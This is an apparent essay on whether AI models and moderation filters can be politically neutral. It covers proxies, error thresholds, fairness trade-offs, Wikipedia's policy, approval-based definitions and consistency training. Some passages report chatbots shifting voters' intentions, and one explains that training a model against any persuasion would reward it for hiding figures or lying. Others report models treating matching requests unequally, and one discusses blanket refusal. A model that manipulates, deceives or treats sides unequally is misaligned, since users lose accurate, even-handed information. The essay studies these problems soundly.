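Sterkenburg also finds a flaw in the step from "the facts cannot justify this assumption" to "values must justify it". If, as David Hume argued, no evidence can ultimately justify the belief that the future will resemble the past, then political values cannot justify it either.

He does not conclude that machine learning is free of values. The designers of the digit reader chose a task with commercial uses and decided that digits from envelopes passing through the Buffalo, New York, post office were representative enough. They measured errors in a way that suited the mathematics of training, although other ways were equally defensible. Facts did not dictate these choices, but most were made for convenience, and it would be odd to call a choice political because it saved computing time. The argument from underdetermination (the fact that evidence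 always fits several conclusions) shows that someone had to choose, but one has to examine the particular choice to see whether it favoured anyone.

### Categories and proxies

Before the small filter above could be built, somebody had to decide what "abusive" means, label the messages, and choose which two features to record. Values enter more plainly at this stage, because the things people care about often can't be measured directly. Developers instead use a proxy, which is something measurable that tends to accompany what they care about.

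COMPAS is a program that estimates for American judges how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Nobody has a complete record of crimes, so when the news organisation ProPublica tested the program, it used rearrest within two years as a proxy. But two people who commit the same offences can have different arrest records if the police patrol one person's street more often. The Olmo team also used a proxy when it scored web pages for quality by their likeness to Reddit explanations and chatbot conversations. A page can be accurate and well written without resembling either.

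A program can also find proxies that its developers never intended. Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias* describes an imaginary program that guesses whether people are good with computers by comparing them with similar people in its training data. If the engineer removes age, the program can produce much the same results from people's trust in Fox News, whose viewers had a median age of 65. COMPAS did not receive defendants' race, but withholding race from a program does not guarantee that its decisions will not follow race. A lender's program, for example, can still pick up applicants' race from their postcodes, which often reveal it.

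A filter could likewise treat political groups differently even if its developer removed every party name from the training data. American conservatives are more likely to say "death tax" where liberals say "estate tax", and the filter could learn to treat the two phrases differently. Swapping party names in a test message would not reveal this.

Johnson argues that removing proxies creates a dilemma, because many of them carry useful information. She imagines a philosophy department that hides applicants' names so that their sex cannot influence the hiring committee. The committee looks at publications instead, but women make up about a quarter of philosophy faculty and write only 14–16% of published philosophy papers. Keeping this criterion therefore disadvantages women, while dropping it means losing what most departments consider a reasonable sign of a good candidate. Johnson adds that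 the idea of a "good candidate" is itself partly a product of the same history, since departments have long defined academic success by publications. Predicting that kind of success more accurately would only reproduce the definition.

This argument goes further than Mitchell's because it shows how a program with no political instructions can treat groups unequally. It also refutes the common belief that a model must be neutral towards a group if it has no information about who belongs to it. But it doesn't show that every proxy is equally bad. Some proxies carry a lot of information about the job and little about the group, and developers can measure both. Developers can also record the sensitive attribute openly and use it to correct the results, as Johnson mentions. They then have to define a correct result, which requires a standard that the data cannot supply.

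### How much each mistake matters

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as abuse, a filter's owners would still have to decide how certain the filter should be before it deletes a message. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists face the same decision whenever they accept a hypothesis, because how sure they need to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Johnson applies this argument to machine learning. A program that detects people can be wrong a quarter of the time if it switches on office lights, but it has to be nearly perfect in a self-driving car.

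One can put the point as a formula. Suppose a filter estimates the probability q that a message is abusive. Leaving an abusive message up does harm L, and removing a civil one does harm R. The expected harm of leaving the message is q × L, and the expected harm of removing it is (1 − q) × R. Removal does less harm when

q > R/(R + L)

If removing a civil message and leaving an abusive one are equally bad mistakes, a filter should remove anything that is more than 50% likely to be abusive. If removing a civil message is three times as bad, the threshold is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, and in the reverse case it is 25%. Training data cannot show which ratio is right, because that depends on how one values free expression against protection from abuse.

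Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Johnson allows that calculating probabilities from fixed evidence might be kept as a small value-free zone, but she thinks it would be of little practical use. COMPAS officially gives only a risk score and leaves the decision to the judge, yet studies have found that such scores sway sentences. A chatbot can follow Jeffrey's advice fairly well by telling the user how uncertain a claim is, but a moderation filter can't, because it has to block the message or let it through.

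Rudner's argument is probably the strongest against value-free machine learning, and even Sterkenburg, who sets it aside, notes that philosophers generally regard it as the strongest. It proves that a working filter must rely on a judgement about how harmful different mistakes are. However, a filter can depend on values and still be neutral between political parties. If its owners set the threshold at 75% for everyone, they have taken a position on the value of free expression without necessarily taking one on taxes or immigration. People who value free expression less will object to the threshold, and if most of them belong to one party, the dispute will become political. Even then, the owners can keep the procedure neutral by applying the same threshold to every side.

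### Fairness measures that conflict

Even if everyone agreed on what abuse is and how bad each mistake would be, in most realistic cases no one could build a filter that was fair by every reasonable measure. This follows from a mathematical result, which the insult ban has already illustrated.

The result grew out of the dispute about COMPAS. In 2016 ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 uses of the program and found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Later analysis showed that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both findings were correct, and the two sides used different measures of fairness.

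Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, showed why the measures conflict. Johnson sets out the three conditions that Kleinberg's group considered. A risk score should be calibrated, so that about 30% of the people with a 30% risk do reoffend. People who reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who do not. When the groups have different base rates and the program makes mistakes, no score can meet all three conditions. The proof holds however the score is calculated, so it also applies to human judges.

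A filter that only answers "remove" or "keep" has no scores to calibrate, but it faces a similar conflict. Let p be the base rate, which here is the share of posts that are abusive. Let TPR be the true positive rate, the share of abusive posts that the filter removes, and FPR the false positive rate, the share of civil posts that it removes by mistake. Out of N posts, pN are abusive, and the filter removes TPR × pN of them. The other (1 − p)N are civil, and it removes FPR × (1 − p)N of those. Precision is the share of removed posts that really are abusive. To find it, one divides the abusive posts removed by all the posts removed, and N cancels out:

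precision = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

Suppose two groups each write 1,000 posts, of which 20% are abusive in group A and 10% in group B. For both groups, the filter flags 80% of the abusive posts (its TPR) and 10% of the other posts (its FPR).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 200 | 100 |
| Abusive posts removed (80%) | 160 | 80 |
| Civil posts | 800 | 900 |
| Civil posts removed (10%) | 80 | 90 |
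| All posts removed | 240 | 170 |
| Precision | 160/240 = 66.7% | 80/170 = 47.1% |

The filter makes errors at the same rates in both groups, but two thirds of the posts it removes from group A deserve removal, compared with fewer than half of those it removes from group B. Members of group B can therefore truthfully say that most removals of their posts are mistakes.

The owners could equalise precision at 66.7% by wrongly removing 40 of group B's civil posts instead of 90, but the false positive rate would then be 4.4% for group B and still 10% for group A. The same conflict arose with the insult ban. Dai and Xiao's equation is the one above, solved for the false positive rate.

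This is the clearest impossibility result in the debate, but it does not apply if the base rates are equal or if the filter never removes a civil post. The conflict shrinks as filters improve. With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, the same two groups would have precisions of 96.0% and 91.3%, a much smaller gap than before.

The theorem also leaves open whether one measure is more appropriate than the others. A person who writes civil posts will mostly care about the false positive rate, which is the chance that a civil post gets deleted. A moderator who reviews deleted posts will care about precision, and the targets of abuse will care about how much of it the filter catches. Johnson points out that people who put the most weight on false positives in the COMPAS dispute are really making Rudner's argument, because they think mistakenly labeling a black defendant dangerous is especially harmful.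 Defenders of programs like COMPAS also argue from harm, saying that judges would make more biased decisions without them. Since the theorem rules out giving both sides everything they want, they have to argue about harm to decide what to give up.

There are two further reasons for caution in applying the result to political bias. The base rate depends on who defines abuse, so a lopsided list of insults can create part of the difference between the groups. The formula also requires a correct label for every item, which a post may have but an essay on abortion does not. The theorem therefore applies much more to the filters around a chatbot than to the slant of its answers.

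### The centre as a position, and silence as a choice

Fisher and colleagues collect the main arguments against political neutrality. They start from a definition that John Rawls considered, under which the state must do nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine rather than another". A comprehensive doctrine is a whole view of how to live, such as a religion. This definition requires neutrality of aim. Rawls, like Patten, thought it impractical to require neutrality of effect as well.

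Fisher and colleagues argue that even the idea of neutrality is not neutral, because it rests on values like tolerance and civility. This is true, since someone who thinks the law should silence heretics will not regard a model that calmly explains a heresy as neutral. But it only shows that neutrality cannot extend to people who reject it altogether. A model could still be neutral between the many people who accept tolerance but disagree about taxes.

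They also argue that the centre is a political position. Suppose one party wants a top tax rate of 20% and another wants 40%. A model that recommends 30% supports a third policy that both parties oppose, so it isn't neutral between them. If a new party then proposes 60%, the midpoint between the lowest and highest proposals moves to 40%, and the second party's unchanged policy becomes the "neutral" one. This is a convincing objection to developers who try to make a model neutral by giving it moderate opinions. It is weaker against a model that describes all three policies and recommends none.

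Fisher and colleagues reply that declining isn't neutral either, because inaction favours the stronger side. They cite the argument that a neutral country often helps the more powerful party in a war. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses to summarise any party's programme during an election could hurt a new party more than the governing party. Voters already know the governing party from years of news coverage, while a new party depends on people looking it up.

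However, whether the chatbot has favoured the governing party depends on what it is compared with. It has favoured that party relative to a chatbot that summarised every programme, but has changed nothing relative to a world without chatbots. Neither comparison is obviously the right one, though the first becomes more natural as people come to rely on chatbots for information. Refusal therefore cannot be neutral in effect under every comparison, but it can still be neutral in aim and procedure, since the developer may not have intended to help any party and may have applied the same rule to all of them.

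Some of their other arguments are weaker. One is that nobody can fully verify neutrality. But something can exist even if people can't verify it perfectly, and experiments can often estimate effects well enough to be useful. Fisher and colleagues also observe that a language model's answers vary at random, so a model could be neutral on average and still lean one way in a particular answer. By Kelly's definition, that lean would not be bias because it isn't systematic.

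Their argument that biased data and human judgements shape every model is more serious, but it is about how difficult neutrality is at present. They call the complete removal of bias an unsolved research problem, which is a weaker claim than calling it impossible.

Despite the title of their paper, Fisher and colleagues want developers to keep pursuing neutrality, and they propose ways to approximate it. They rely on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who was sceptical of the neutral state but wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Developers can try to make a model more neutral even if perfect neutrality does not exist, because people can often compare two things without an ideal example of either. If one model refuses 40% of conservative requests and 10% of matching progressive ones, and another refuses 12% and 10%, the second is more even in its refusals.

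The fairness example shows a limit of Raz's point. When the filter's owners equalised its precision, they made its false positive rates less equal, so the filter became more neutral by one measure and less neutral by another. Anyone who calls a model "nearly neutral" therefore has to say by which measure, and Raz's point does not help them choose one.

### Whether the charge of bias keeps its force

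If every standpoint is biased, it is hard to see how calling something biased can be a criticism. A developer accused of political bias could answer that the accuser is biased too. Antony called this problem the bias paradox. She noticed it in feminist philosophy, where some writers criticised science for its male bias and also denied that anyone could be impartial.

Her solution was to give up the idea that all bias is bad and to ask which biases help people find the truth. The assumption that light comes from above usually helps them do so. Johnson contrasts it with an imaginary case in which a mathematics department rejects an applicant, Mary, because the evaluator believes that women are bad at abstract thought. Both biases fill a gap in the evidence, but the evaluator's leads him to ignore Mary's excellent grades. A critic can object to that without claiming to be free of bias.

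This works well for questions that have a true answer, so it gives people who equate bias with inaccuracy much of what they want. It doesn't help with questions that may not have a true answer, such as what the tax rate should be or how much free expression is worth. For those questions, people who call a model biased have to appeal to some other standard that the developer also accepts.

Such standards are more common than the argument about neutrality implies. Supporters of rival teams agree on the rules of the game, and rival parties usually agree on how to count votes. In the study of Twitter suspensions, even all-Republican panels gave lower ratings to the news sites that Trump's supporters shared more often. Such agreement doesn't make a standard neutral from every point of view, but a developer who accepts the standard can't dismiss a complaint based on it as merely the other side's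 opinion.

A charge of bias loses much of its force when the sides share no standard. Kelly discusses opponents who accuse each other of bias over a question like abortion, with equally good reasons on each side. He thinks the person who is actually unbiased may be in a better position to hold firm. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews critic disagrees, and compares this person to someone who has an inner compass but no evidence that it works. He will point north every time he is blindfolded and spun round, but he has no more reason to trust himself than someone who is guessing. The same applies to a developer who is sure that its model is neutral but can offer no evidence that its critics would accept.

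## The view that a fair procedure can come close to neutrality

One way to find evidence that a model's critics would accept is to ask them. Two people who will never agree about abortion may still agree that an article on the subject treats them both fairly. Supporters of this approach see neutrality as a way of treating disputes, and think a writer or a chatbot can come close to it without settling who is right. They mostly accept the philosophical case against perfect neutrality, but want a procedure that people on opposing sides can tolerate.

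### Wikipedia's rule for describing disputes

Wikipedia's volunteers have been trying to approach neutrality through a fair procedure since 2001. An early version of the site's neutral point of view policy required them to present ideas "in such a fashion that both supporters and opponents can agree". Jimmy Wales, one of the site's founders, meant agreement among "essentially rational people", because some ideologues will accept only their own view.

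The method is to describe a dispute without joining it. An editor who believes that corporations are criminals may not write that they are, but she may write that some people believe it, explain their reasons, and give the other side's case. The policy defines a fact as something that nobody seriously disputes, whether or not it is true. Editors can turn an opinion into a fact by saying who holds it, for example by replacing "God exists" with "Thomas Aquinas believed that God exists."

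The policy does not define the neutral point of view as an intermediate opinion, so the objection that the centre is itself a political position does not apply to it. The policy also does not claim that objectivity exists. It leaves as an empirical question whether a dispute can be described to the satisfaction of all its main participants. The article on abortion was an early success. In 2001 advocates were using it to trade barbs, until editors replaced these with a sympathetic account of each position.

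Wikipedia also has a rule of due weight. Views with more support get more space, and the views of tiny minorities usually get none, which is why the article on the Earth does not present the case that it is flat. This helps prevent false balance, but editors need a way to measure support. The early policy offered two, a view's share "among experts on the subject, or among the concerned parties". These can give very different results. If 95% of economists oppose a tariff that 60% of voters support, the case for the tariff gets a sentence or two by the first measure and more than half the article by the second. Under the current rule, editors go by a view's prominence in published, reliable sources, and how common it is among the public is explicitly excluded.

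The main dispute about the policy is over this choice. Larry Sanger, a philosopher who co-founded Wikipedia, argues in *Revive the original neutrality policy* that articles should stay out of divisive political and religious questions "even if one side is dominant in academia or mainstream media". His Washington Examiner opinion piece, *What happened to Wikipedia's neutrality?*, gives the example of Wikipedia labelling the Republican Party "right-wing to far-right" and the Democratic Party "center to center-left". The source for the Republican label was a Swedish institute that surveys political scientists, most of whom, Sanger says, are left-wing. If he is right about them, an editor can follow the rule and still produce a slanted article.

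Molly White, who writes a newsletter about technology, is less sympathetic and describes Sanger's complaint as mostly about how little Wikipedia cites outlets like Fox News. Both descriptions could be fair, since even an accurate rule about sources can exclude more of one side's outlets. In *Enable competing articles*, Sanger proposes letting editors write rival articles from declared standpoints, which largely gives up on a text that everyone can accept.

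In June 2026 Wikipedia's editors banned Sanger indefinitely. *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’* (Bandler, 2026) reports that they accused him of canvassing outside the site for a project to change its rules, which he denies. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026) defends the ban because of how Sanger promoted the draft project, which it says was not itself an offence. An administrator told 404 Media that Sanger had ignored a warning two months earlier. Because the ban was for his conduct, it isn't evidence about who is right on due weight.

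The procedure also depends heavily on who carries it out. Articles edited by many people with opposing views tend to be at least as neutral as comparable reference works, while articles by a few like-minded editors tend to reflect their opinions. Neutrality is a founding principle of every language edition of Wikipedia, but the Croatian edition, which had a small core of active editors, became notorious between 2013 and 2021 for promoting nationalism. A developer can easily train a chatbot to imitate the tone of a Wikipedia article, but nobody with an opposing view will edit the chatbot's answer before the user reads it.

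### Why a neutral model must be able to change minds

A chatbot also talks with its readers and may influence them. In early 2024, Yujin Potter and colleagues had American voters discuss politics with several language models. People of every political orientation became more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, then running against Donald Trump. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, notes that the shift was as large as two percentage points, more than Trump's later margin in the popular vote. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, add that the experiment had 935 participants and that the conversations reduced support for Trump among roughly 20% of his supporters.

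Although the models were not told to persuade anyone, the instruction to include their "own subjective thoughts" probably made the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary conversation. The models are also long out of date, so the experiment is better evidence that such an effect can occur than of how large it would be today.

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a model trained to have no effect on anyone's politics would be much worse than one that sometimes persuades people. A developer could train such a model by repeating the experiment many times and adjusting the model until voting intentions stopped moving. But suppose a voter supports a candidate because she thinks his plan will cut her taxes, and she asks a chatbot how much she would save. If her taxes would rise, the correct answer may well change her vote. Training that penalises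 every change of mind would therefore reward the model for hiding the figure, arguing against it or lying about it. AI safety researchers had already found the same problem with robots. Penalising a robot for any change to its surroundings also rewards it for stopping other people from changing them.

A shift towards Biden therefore does not prove that the models were biased. If they gave voters accurate information that the voters had lacked, the shift may have been an improvement, but if they left out whatever favoured Trump, it was manipulation. The shift would be the same size in either case. This is a strong argument against using zero persuasion as a training target, but it does not show that the models in the experiment persuaded fairly, or how to tell fair persuasion from unfair.

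### Maximum equal approval

Stray's answer is to let the two sides judge. He calls his proposal "maximum equal approval" and describes it as a way to put numbers on Wikipedia's policy. It works as follows:

1. Write several possible answers to a controversial question.
2. Survey people on each side of the issue, and ask whether each answer fairly includes their view. The answer may include other views as well.
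3. Calculate the percentage of each side that says yes.
4. Choose the answer with the highest approval that all sides reach together.

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot about rent control, and that a survey gives these results for three possible answers:

| Answer | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Gap | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided: argues for rent control | 85% | 35% | 50 points | 35% |
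| Two-sided: gives the best case for and against | 64% | 62% | 2 points | 62% |
| Vague: says that housing is complicated | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50% |

Stray's original wording requires the same percentage of each side to approve. Read strictly, this picks the vague answer, although both sides prefer the two-sided one. A rule that looks at the lower of each answer's two approval rates, and picks the answer for which that rate is highest, chooses the two-sided answer instead.

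Stray and his colleagues fixed the problem in a different way in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (the 2026 paper whose position the introduction described). They first throw out every answer that another answer beats with one side without doing worse with the other. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The vague answer is not on it, because the two-sided answer does better with both sides. The one-sided answer stays, since nothing else pleases the left as much. From the frontier they then choose the most balanced answer:

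y* = the answer y on the frontier with the smallest f(s₁, s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores, and f measures the imbalance between them. If f is the gap |s₁ − s₂|, the two-sided answer is more balanced, with a gap of 2 points compared with 50 for the other answer.

Other measures of imbalance can give different results when there are only a few answers to choose from. If the frontier consisted of one answer with 90% and 60% approval from the two sides and another with 58% and 70%, the second would have the smaller gap, but the first would have the higher minimum. In theory, the measures agree if small changes of wording can always raise one side's approval a little while lowering the other's, because some answer on the frontier then has exactly equal approval from both sides, and it is the best answer by every reasonable measure.

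### What happened when people rated the answers

The team tested the definition on 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. It took 200 questions from Reddit, many of them angry or leading, and collected answers of about 150 words from five companies' models. It also had GPT-5.4 write one answer for each side and a balanced answer with equally long paragraphs for both. Participants stated their position on an issue and then rated an answer without knowing which model had written it. Their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" was scored from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), with 0.5 meaning that they neither agreed nor disagreed.

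| Answer | Average score, conservative side | Average score, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People liked the balanced answers only slightly less than answers that took their own side, and on every issue at least one tested answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. This is good evidence for the view's central claim, that people who disagree about an issue can agree about an answer.

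Grok's scores resemble those of the vague answer in the rent control example. They were almost equal for liberals and conservatives, but both sides preferred the balanced answers, and Grok's answers were on the frontier for only one issue in 20. The scores were also close partly because of averaging, since Grok's answers pleased liberals more on some issues and conservatives more on others.

The approval was fairly lukewarm, though. The score of 0.68 is an average rating between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree", not the share of people who approved. The balanced answer was also the best choice by the team's definition on only 12 of the 20 issues, so two paragraphs of equal length do not guarantee neutrality in this sense. On abortion, conservatives' approval dropped by 26% when they read a balanced answer instead of one that took their side. Some participants objected to any balance,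 including one who wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

Approval is also limited as a test of fairness because people can only object to what they notice. Both sides may approve of an answer about rent control that leaves out an important study neither has heard of. Stray expects each side to catch weak versions of its own arguments and misleading versions of its opponents'. This seems plausible for familiar disputes like abortion, but less so for a new bill that few people have read.

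### Who counts as a side

The survey could take the sides of each issue from existing opinion polls, which mostly ask whether people support or oppose a policy. But a chatbot has to answer questions that no pollster has asked, and many disputes have more than two sides.

The definition extends easily to three sides, but adding a side can change the result a great deal, and can give the added group something close to a veto. Suppose that two large groups each give one answer 65% approval, and a small third group gives it 10%. A second answer gets 40% from each large group and 30% from the small one. Without the small group, the first answer wins. If the small group counts as a side and answers are ranked by their lowest approval from any side, the second answer wins, and approval in both large groups is 40% instead of 65%.

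*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* suggests that if an answer has room for k positions and the population has n people, any like-minded group of at least n/k people should have a position that represents it. In a town of 1,000 people, for example, a group of 250 would qualify if the answer had room for four positions. The rule considers how many people are in a group, regardless of how plausible their ideas are. Because the result depends on the population, an answer about guns that is neutral in Texas may not be neutral in Japan. That is awkward for anyone who wants a single standard, but it seems right if the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of the people who use the model.

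A group that qualifies counts as much as one several times its size. The team sees this as protection for minorities. Critics of formal equality, such as the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, argue that treating unequal groups identically preserves their inequality. The team replies that both sides often claim to be the weaker one, and that favouring either would drive the other away.

Counting people causes the most trouble when many of them believe something false. Imagine that an accurate answer about the cause of global warming gets 90% approval from people who accept the science and 30% from people who reject it, while an answer that calls the cause "disputed" gets 60% from both. Both answers are on the frontier, and the procedure picks the false one. Stray and his colleagues expect people to mark down misleading answers, which would make the accurate answer more likely to be chosen.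 But if each answer is judged by the lower of its two approval figures, the accurate answer would win only if approval of the false one among people who accept the science fell below 30%.

They leave this question for future research. In a 2025 project plan, *Politically Neutral AI*, Stray planned to include questions with well-established factual answers, but the 2026 survey covered only questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon. Its good results therefore don't show that the procedure is safe for factual questions.

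Wikipedia handles this case better, because reliable sources overwhelmingly agree about the cause of global warming, but Sanger's complaint that the sources lean politically then applies. The best available combination is probably for a developer to use sources for factual questions and approval for questions of value. Someone would still have to decide which questions are factual, which is difficult for disputes like the one about gender.

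### Four simpler techniques

Surveying thousands of people about every answer is impractical, so developers mostly rely on simpler rules. Fisher and colleagues list eight ways to approximate neutrality, four of which are rules for how to treat disputes or users. In the formal definitions, M is the model, x is the user's request, and M(x) is the set of answers the model gives.

| Technique | Formal definition | What the model does | Main costs |
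|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | M(x) = ∅ | Gives no answer | The user gets no help and no information |
| Avoidance | dist(M(x), {y*}) > k | Stays at least a distance k in meaning from y*, the answer the user wanted | The reply can be confusing, and the user still lacks the answer |
| Reasonable pluralism | M(x) = {y₁, y₂, …, yₘ} | Presents all m reasonable viewpoints | Answers get long, and weak views can look as good as strong ones |
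| Uniform neutrality | M(x given K) ≈ M(x given L) | Gives nearly the same answer whether the information about the user is K or L | The model cannot adapt to the user |

Refusal is easy to understand and hard to mistake for an opinion, but it can harm people who need the information. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a minority group that cannot find out what its rights are.

Avoidance gives the user a little more. A model asked what share of the budget should go to schools might reply that schools serve children from 5 to 18. (An entirely unrelated reply would also count under the formula, which sets a minimum distance from the wanted answer but no maximum.) Even a purely factual reply can suggest an answer. If the model says that schools currently get 30%, some readers will take this as an endorsement of 30%.

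Reasonable pluralism is the closest to Wikipedia's policy, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable. The term comes from John Rawls, who left "reasonable" vague. A test by Fisher and colleagues of models from 2024 and early 2025 shows how much depends on this decision. They turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions and decided that a good model should simply answer them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 68.8% of them, which the researchers counted against it. Most readers would probably agree with the researchers about slavery, but the declaration also includes a right to paid holidays, and plenty of people think governments should leave holidays to employers.

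The researchers propose two ways to make such decisions. A developer can write fixed rules, which outsiders can inspect but work badly for difficult questions, or it can use the preferences of many users, which adapt more easily but may let the majority decide which minority views count as reasonable. Wikipedia's use of published sources is a third way, and the proposal to count everyone who holds a view is a fourth. All four still require a decision, but they move it away from the individual answer, where a developer could easily adjust it to suit a favourite side.

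In theory, uniform neutrality has the fewest drawbacks. Someone who asks where to register to vote should get an equally useful reply in a conservative state and a liberal one. However, a model that praised the same party to every user would also satisfy the formula. In their description, Fisher and colleagues say that a model should also treat similar topics alike, for example by expressing a similar sentiment about Trump and Obama. The formula does not capture this because it compares responses to the same request from different users, and testing how a model treats similar topics requires changing the request.

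### Training a model to treat matching requests alike

Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, did this by asking models to argue for and against both topics in each of 50 pairs, including socialism and capitalism, and Obama and Reagan. GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" on any religion and offered to criticise particular doctrines and movements instead. Either answer might look reasonable on its own, so a survey that asks people to approve single answers could easily miss the difference.

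The researchers used another AI model to score the answers. For "sentiment consistency", it compared the two answers in a pair and checked for unequal framing, such as caveats on only one side. For "helpfulness consistency", it scored how fully each answer did what the user had asked. A model being tested needs to do well on both, because it could treat the sides alike by hedging about everything, which is unhelpful, or be helpful by adopting whatever slant the user suggests, which is manipulative.

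They then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small Chinese model, on about 1,000 prompts, half for each goal. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. For sentiment, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer for each topic, then placed Qwen's answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), so the training did not directly compare the two answers in a pair. An answer at 3, midway between the samples, received the highest score. The researchers multiplied this score by a separate helpfulness score, so a perfectly balanced but useless answer received a zero.

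| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |

A small model thus overtook much larger ones after brief training. Gemini had judged the answers during training, but GPT-5.5 scored these results, so the improvement did not come merely from fitting answers to Gemini's judgments. Instructions alone were less effective. Giving Claude Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness raised its sentiment consistency but lowered its helpfulness by about as much.

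The name "helpfulness consistency" is somewhat misleading, because the measure is an average over single answers. A model that scored 100% on one side's requests and 50% on the other's would get 75%, the same as a model that scored 75% on both. The researchers also used a test from Anthropic that does compare how a model handles opposing requests, and Qwen's score on it rose from 82% to 98%. Before the training, Qwen's choices in hypothetical trade-offs had implied that it valued the lives of some racial groups more than others. The training reduced these differences even though it had not covered them.

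These impressive results suggest that much of the unequal treatment in current models is avoidable. But Gemini's sample answers determine what counts as "balanced". If its left-leaning samples are mild and its right-leaning samples extreme, the midpoint will lie to the right of where most people would put it, and training will teach the model to aim for that point. Phan and colleagues checked the samples from several models before choosing Gemini's, but they have not tried samples written by people. They also found that the training made Qwen's policy preferences more centrist, and acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily what most people would agree on.

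Someone also has to choose the pairs. The researchers treat Islam as the left's counterpart to Christianity, which reflects American political arguments more than the religions themselves, and a conservative Muslim might find it strange. Even in a sensible pair, the two members can differ in ways that matter. Obama and Reagan both served eight years as president, but they made different decisions with different results, so a model that criticised them equally harshly on every subject would sometimes have to invent a fault or overlook one.

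## The view that disclosure and a choice of models should replace neutrality

Every procedure for approaching neutrality requires somebody to decide who counts as a side or where the midpoint lies. Some researchers conclude that nobody should make those decisions for everyone. They would let models favor a side, have developers disclose which one, and let users choose among the models.

Tijl De Bie, a computer scientist at Ghent University, takes this position. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". He compares AI with journalism, which is never free of values either. Liberal democracies deal with this by protecting press freedom, and De Bie suggests a similar "freedom of AI", with rules against monopolies. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes the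 same comparison. The CFA Institute (2026) quotes his warning against leaving AI assistants "under the proprietary control of a handful of companies" in the United States or China.

This view is attractive partly because people can act on it without first agreeing on a standard. It also limits the damage from mistakes, because one developer's misjudgment about fairness affects only that developer's users, whereas a mistake in a universal standard would affect everyone.

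### Labels, matching and variety

Four of the eight techniques that Fisher and colleagues list serve this aim. In their definitions, i and j stand for particular slants.

| Technique | Formal definition | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Output transparency | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | The model gives an answer yᵢ together with b(i), a description of that answer's slant |
| System transparency | Mᵢ, B(i) | The developer publishes B(i), a description of how the whole system Mᵢ leans |
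| Reflective neutrality | For every user Uⱼ, use Mⱼ | Each user gets a model that shares the user's own slant |
| Neutrality through diversity | Var({M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)}) > k | The answers of the n models in use vary by more than a threshold k |

With output transparency, an answer that argues for rent control might end with a note that it mainly gives the left's case. The model can write the note itself, but training that made the answer one-sided may also make the note wrong. Fisher and colleagues would therefore prefer an outside classifier, though in 2025 they knew of none built to rate political bias. They also cite evidence that models can influence people's political decisions even when people know the model is slanted.

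For whole systems, they propose a "Political Nutrition Label" that would show a model's slant separately for, say, economic and social issues, and describe the training data and the people who evaluated the model. The labels would differ by country and language.

A label such as "leans left" seems to bring back the problem of defining neutrality, because it only makes sense relative to some centre. A label can avoid this by listing the model's answers to a set of questions, or by showing how far they are from other models' answers. Somebody still has to pick the questions, but users can at least read them and decide whether the choice was fair.

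Labels also have to be accurate. As the line missing from Grok's published prompts showed, disclosure by the developer needs some outside check.

Reflective neutrality takes its name from therapists who repeat a patient's thought back without judging it. The procedure is neutral because the developer applies one rule to every user, but the answers can be as partisan as the users. Developers can implement reflective neutrality fairly easily by storing a separate system prompt for each person.

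The definition of neutrality through diversity can't distinguish a one-sided set of models from a balanced one with the same variance. Suppose researchers score models from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right). Four models that score −2, −2, 0 and 0 have a variance of 1, and so do four that score −1, −1, +1 and +1. Both sets would pass or fail any variance threshold together, even though the first has no model right of centre. The formula also counts every model equally, however few people use it. A better test would compare the answers people receive with the range of those people's opinions.

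### Whether models from different creators differ

The claim that models share their makers' politics comes largely from work by De Bie's group. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models about 3,991 politically relevant people, in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. They asked for descriptions rather than opinions, because people more often ask a chatbot who somebody is than what it thinks of them. A typical first prompt was "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then showed the same model its description in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a scale from "very negative" to "very positive".

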